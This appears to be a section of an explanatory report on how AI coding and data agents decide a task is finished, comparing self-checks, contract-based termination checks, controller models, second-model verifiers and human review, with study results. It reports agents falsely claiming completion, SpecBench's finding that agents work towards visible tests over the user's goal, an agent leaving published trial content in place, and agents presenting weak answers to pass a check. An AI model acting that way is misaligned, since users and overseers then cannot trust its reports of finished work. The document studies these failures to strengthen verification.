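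OpenAI added a similar command to Codex in April. It keeps Codex looping until Codex judges the goal complete or runs out of budget (Willison 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* recommends that a goal define six things: the outcome, the evidence that will prove it, what must not get worse, which files and tools Codex may use, how it should choose its next attempt, and when it should give up and report. A goal that names a benchmark and a target time, and requires the correctness tests to keep passing, is stronger than "improve performance."

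Before marking a goal complete, Codex has to compare it with evidence such as files and test results. Reaching the budget limit doesn't count as completion. But the model that did the work also makes the comparison and decides whether the goal is complete, even when the evidence comes from outside the agent. According to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, Codex stops when it is "confident" that it has reached the stopping condition.

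In the coding tool Kiro, the agent also works out the acceptance criteria from the user's goal and verifies its own work, for up to five rounds by default. xAI's *Introducing /goal* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own checklist and works until it has completed and verified the task. Of these four tools, only Claude Code's documentation describes a separate model as the judge.

Users can make the agent's own checking stricter by writing down what it must check. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) describes a 25-hour run in which Codex built a design tool of about 30,000 lines of code. Choi's written specification included a "Done when" list, so that the agent wouldn't build "something impressive but wrong". Each stage also had its own checks, and Codex had to repair any failure before moving on. Choi didn't repeat the run without these written instructions, so it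 is unclear how much they helped.

### Evidence-Carrying Termination

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, takes the decision away from the agent completely. The design, called Evidence-Carrying Termination, works in four steps:

1. Before the run, a contract sets out the required answers, the calculations allowed for each one, and the subjects and dates that the evidence must cover. The agent can't change the contract.
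2. During the run, software saves a receipt for each tool call. The receipt records the source of the result, whether the call succeeded, and which subjects and dates it covers.
3. To stop, the agent submits a certificate. For every required answer, this gives a value, the receipts that support it and the calculation used.
4. An ordinary program, with no AI in it, compares the certificate with the contract and the receipts, and repeats each calculation. If anything fails, the program returns the reasons and the agent continues.

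Suppose the retailer's contract requires repeat orders for the first and second quarters and the change between them. The agent's certificate gives 4,000 and 3,600, each with a receipt for a database query, and a change of −400. The program subtracts the first figure from the second, gets −400 and accepts the certificate. It would have rejected the certificate if the second-quarter figure were missing, if the receipt for that figure covered only April and May, or if the agent had given the change as −500.

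Liu first tested the design on saved examples of work that an agent should not have treated as finished. Each of 36 tasks appeared in eight versions, each with a different fault, such as a missing answer or a receipt for the wrong dates. The program accepted none of the 288 faulty examples, while a critic from an existing agent accepted 252. The program's result was almost guaranteed, because Liu chose faults that match what it checks.

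The second test is more informative because the agent could keep working after a rejection. It used 22 new tasks with invented data. The agent started each task three times with all the evidence it needed and three times with some of it missing but still obtainable. The main comparison was with a controller built around the existing critic. Liu also tried a language model that read the full record of the run.

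| What decides | Stopped too early (66 incomplete starts) | Rejected finished work (66 complete starts) | Completed with supporting evidence (all 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-Carrying Termination | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Comparison controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language model with the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 |

Completion rates were similar, at 73% for Liu's design and 70% for the controller. Both accepted all the finished work, so the difference comes from the incomplete starts, where Liu's design led to 31 supported completions and the controller to 26. The other 35 runs under Liu's design ended without a supported answer, in a test that allowed only four decisions and three extra tool calls. The check therefore mostly replaced false completions with visibly unfinished work, which is better for the person who receives it but still has to be completed.

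Each run needed 0.9 more decisions, about 4,650 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds than the controller, and cost a quarter of a cent more. These figures leave out the time a person would need to write the contract, which could easily matter more than any of them for a one-off report.

The tasks were also small and artificial. They came in six forms, such as looking up a value, adding a column or ranking items, and Liu tested only one model setup. The program can repeat only calculations from a fixed list, so it couldn't confirm that a customer's comment is a complaint about prices. An accepted certificate shows only that the answers follow from the recorded evidence. The database could still be wrong, the software could record a result incorrectly, or the contract could omit something important.

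### When good judgment raises costs

An October 2026 experiment had a less encouraging result. In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, Vats (2026) tested whether a cheap model could save money by supervising an agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs that agents do by typing commands.

Software consulted a controller whenever the agent's commands failed repeatedly, the agent repeated itself, ten steps had passed, or the agent asked to finish. During the work, the controller could let the agent continue, advise it to investigate or change its approach, or abandon the run. When the agent asked to finish, the controller could agree or tell it to verify each requirement first.

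Vats compared five arrangements by running each one three times on each of 21 tasks, for a total of 315 runs. One arrangement had no controller, one used fixed rules, one used the model Claude Haiku 5.5, and one used Jev, a model built for choosing between fixed options. The fifth was a placebo that chose at random, picking each option as often as Jev had in earlier trial runs.

| Controller | Tasks passed | Cost per attempt | Requests to verify per attempt |
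|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | $0.177 | – |
| Fixed rules | 73.0% | $0.191 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | $0.213 | 1.30 |
| Jev | 73.0% | $0.206 | 0.51 |
| Random choices | 71.4% | $0.156 | 0.33 |

In a task-by-task comparison, Jev raised costs by an average of 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 36%) with no change in the pass rate. Jev's own fees were about 0.1% of spending, so the extra cost came from what the agent did after receiving advice. Random choices cost no more than using no controller. None of the differences in pass rate was statistically reliable.

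Jev's estimates did contain useful information. Given one run that passed and one that failed, Jev would rate the passing run as more likely to be complete 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the estimates were far too low, giving finish requests an average 50% chance of being complete when 87% of them were. They would have triggered verification in 29 of 53 cases, and in 23 of those the work was already correct.

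Under the stopping rule, if unfinished work would waste 20 minutes and a check takes five, a check is worthwhile only when the chance that the work is complete is below 75%. Jev gave the 29 doubtful cases less than a 50% chance of being complete, so the rule called for checking them. But 79% of them were complete, and at that rate the checks would not have been worth the time. A controller can therefore rank cases well and still give bad advice if it uses the wrong threshold.

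A better threshold would have helped only a little, because few of the agent's finish requests were wrong. Without a controller, 17 of the 63 attempts failed, and ten of those reached a time or money limit without a finish request. Even catching and repairing all of the other seven would have raised the pass rate only from 73% to 84%. Abandoning hopeless runs might have saved more money, but no controller ever abandoned one. All 15 attempts at one task, for example, failed by reaching a limit.

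With only 21 tasks, 14 of them easy, Vats can't rule out a rise or fall of about 11 to 13 percentage points in the pass rate. The cost result is firmer, since Jev was more expensive on 15 of the 21 tasks.

The two studies are compatible. Liu deliberately started half the runs with evidence missing, and the controller accepted an incomplete answer in 40 of those runs, so a check had many mistakes to catch. Liu's program also reported to the agent exactly what was missing, while Vats's controllers could send only general advice.

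Checks seem to help much more when they add new information. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways of checking work on seven coding models, which solved about 55% of a set of Terminal-Bench tasks without help. Rejecting the agent's first attempt to finish and telling it to continue raised accuracy by two to six percentage points on average, but cost at least 60% more. Having a separate model run its own checks and report what it found raised accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 points and cost 13% to 25% more. In one case, an agent wrote a pattern for finding dates in log files that passed its own tests. The separate model tried the pattern on a line with the date before the network address and found that it missed the date, so the agent fixed it.

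Rechecking can do damage. When one agent in the same study was told to recheck its work, it published trial content during its tests, left that content in place and failed the task.

### What each kind of check misses

The main options are tests that run the product, a fixed rule applied to its files or records, a second model, and a person. Each is good at finding different faults.

| Check | What it finds well | What it often misses |
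|---|---|---|
| Tests | Features that fail when they run | Situations that nobody wrote a test for |
| Fixed rule | Missing items, wrong dates, faulty arithmetic | Any fault the rule doesn't describe |
| Second model | Missing output and overlooked cases | Wrong values, if it interprets the task as the agent did |
| Person | Results that don't serve their purpose | Details, especially when tired or outside their expertise |

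Passing tests is weaker evidence of correctness for large programs than for small ones. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a specification and tests for individual features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. Leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* treats the gap as a sign that agents work towards the tests instead of the user's goal, although ordinary mistakes in combining features could also contribute.

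Fixed rules are more dependable when someone has written them for the task. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the saved state of an application agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language model with the same checklist agreed on 95. However, as *VReAct* (2026) points out, such a rule passes any work that is wrong in a way the rule doesn't cover. It can also be too strict, as when a rule that looks for a file called "report.pdf" rejects a good report with another name.

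A second model needs less preparation, but it can share the first one's mistakes. In *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), a model inspected the saved results of 108 computer tasks without seeing the agent's account of its work. In one case, it noticed that the agent had saved only eight of 14 calendar events. But it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results it inspected. Most of those 68 contained wrong values or reasoning errors, and the checking model reached the same wrong answer from the same material. Even so, removing the check lowered the share of tasks completed perfectly from 26.9% to 23.1%.

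A second model used to check an agent also sometimes rejects good work. In *D3-Gym* (2026), a model disagreed with a person about four of 52 data-analysis results, each time rejecting work the person had accepted. *MultiVerse* (2026) reports that a model rejected two correct answers because it read only the final message, and the agent had given those answers earlier in the conversation.

People take more time, and they make mistakes too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert reviewed 30 apparently successful runs from an existing benchmark and judged eight of them to be failures. In one, the agent had to find a product whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it found one with a mobile screenshot. OpenAI notes that people approve commands they don't fully understand because they are tired or lack the expertise. But unlike a fixed rule, a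 person who knows why the work is needed can object to a problem that nobody thought to cover in the requirements.

Combining checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes mathematics in a form computers can verify. Each file the agent creates must first compile. A program then searches it for markers of unfinished proofs, and finally a model judges whether it meets the goal. The compiler can catch a faulty proof that the model would overlook, but it would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, which the model might notice. Any edit cancels the earlier compiler result, so the agent can't rely on a pass from before it changed the file.

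### Writing the list of requirements

All these checks depend on someone knowing what to look for. Suppose the retailer had 10,000 customers at the start of the year, 2,000 of them closed their accounts without ordering again, and 6,000 of the others placed another order. The true share who came back is 60%, but an agent whose query leaves out closed accounts will divide 6,000 by 8,000 and report 75%.

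| Requirement | Result for the report that says 75% |
|---|---|
| Every figure comes from a recorded database query | Passes |
| A colleague can repeat every calculation | Passes, because the same query gives 75% again |
| The report covers the whole year | Passes |
| The study includes every customer at the start of the year | Fails, because it includes 8,000 of 10,000 |

Evidence-Carrying Termination would accept the report if its contract contained only the first three requirements. The fourth requirement, which a simple count can test, would expose the mistake, and a better checking program wouldn't make up for leaving it out.

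The fourth requirement also determines who the study covers, so writing it is a planning decision. If the data scientist leaves the list to the agent, as is the default in Kiro, the agent helps set the goal as well as pursue it. An agent that takes "customers" to mean people with open accounts will probably omit closed accounts from its list too, and then pass its own check. OpenAI suggests a compromise for Codex, in which the agent drafts the goal and the user tightens it before work begins. The data scientist can read a short list of requirements much faster than a long series of queries, and can still correct the question before the agent builds anything on it.

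However, nobody can list every requirement in advance. The data scientist may not think about closed accounts until 75% looks suspiciously high. So it is worth having a person read an early draft, even if every automatic check has passed, and adding whatever they notice to the list.

A list can also require too much. If the report must identify the cause of the decline, and the sales records don't contain it, the agent can satisfy the check only by presenting a weak explanation as the answer. If it doesn't do that, it will keep working until it reaches a limit, unless it can hand the job back, as the agents in ImpasseBench can. For research, OpenAI recommends asking for a report that separates confirmed findings from approximate ones, blocked claims and remaining uncertainty. The data scientist could require the agent either to identify the cause or to show which records it searched and what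 data is missing.
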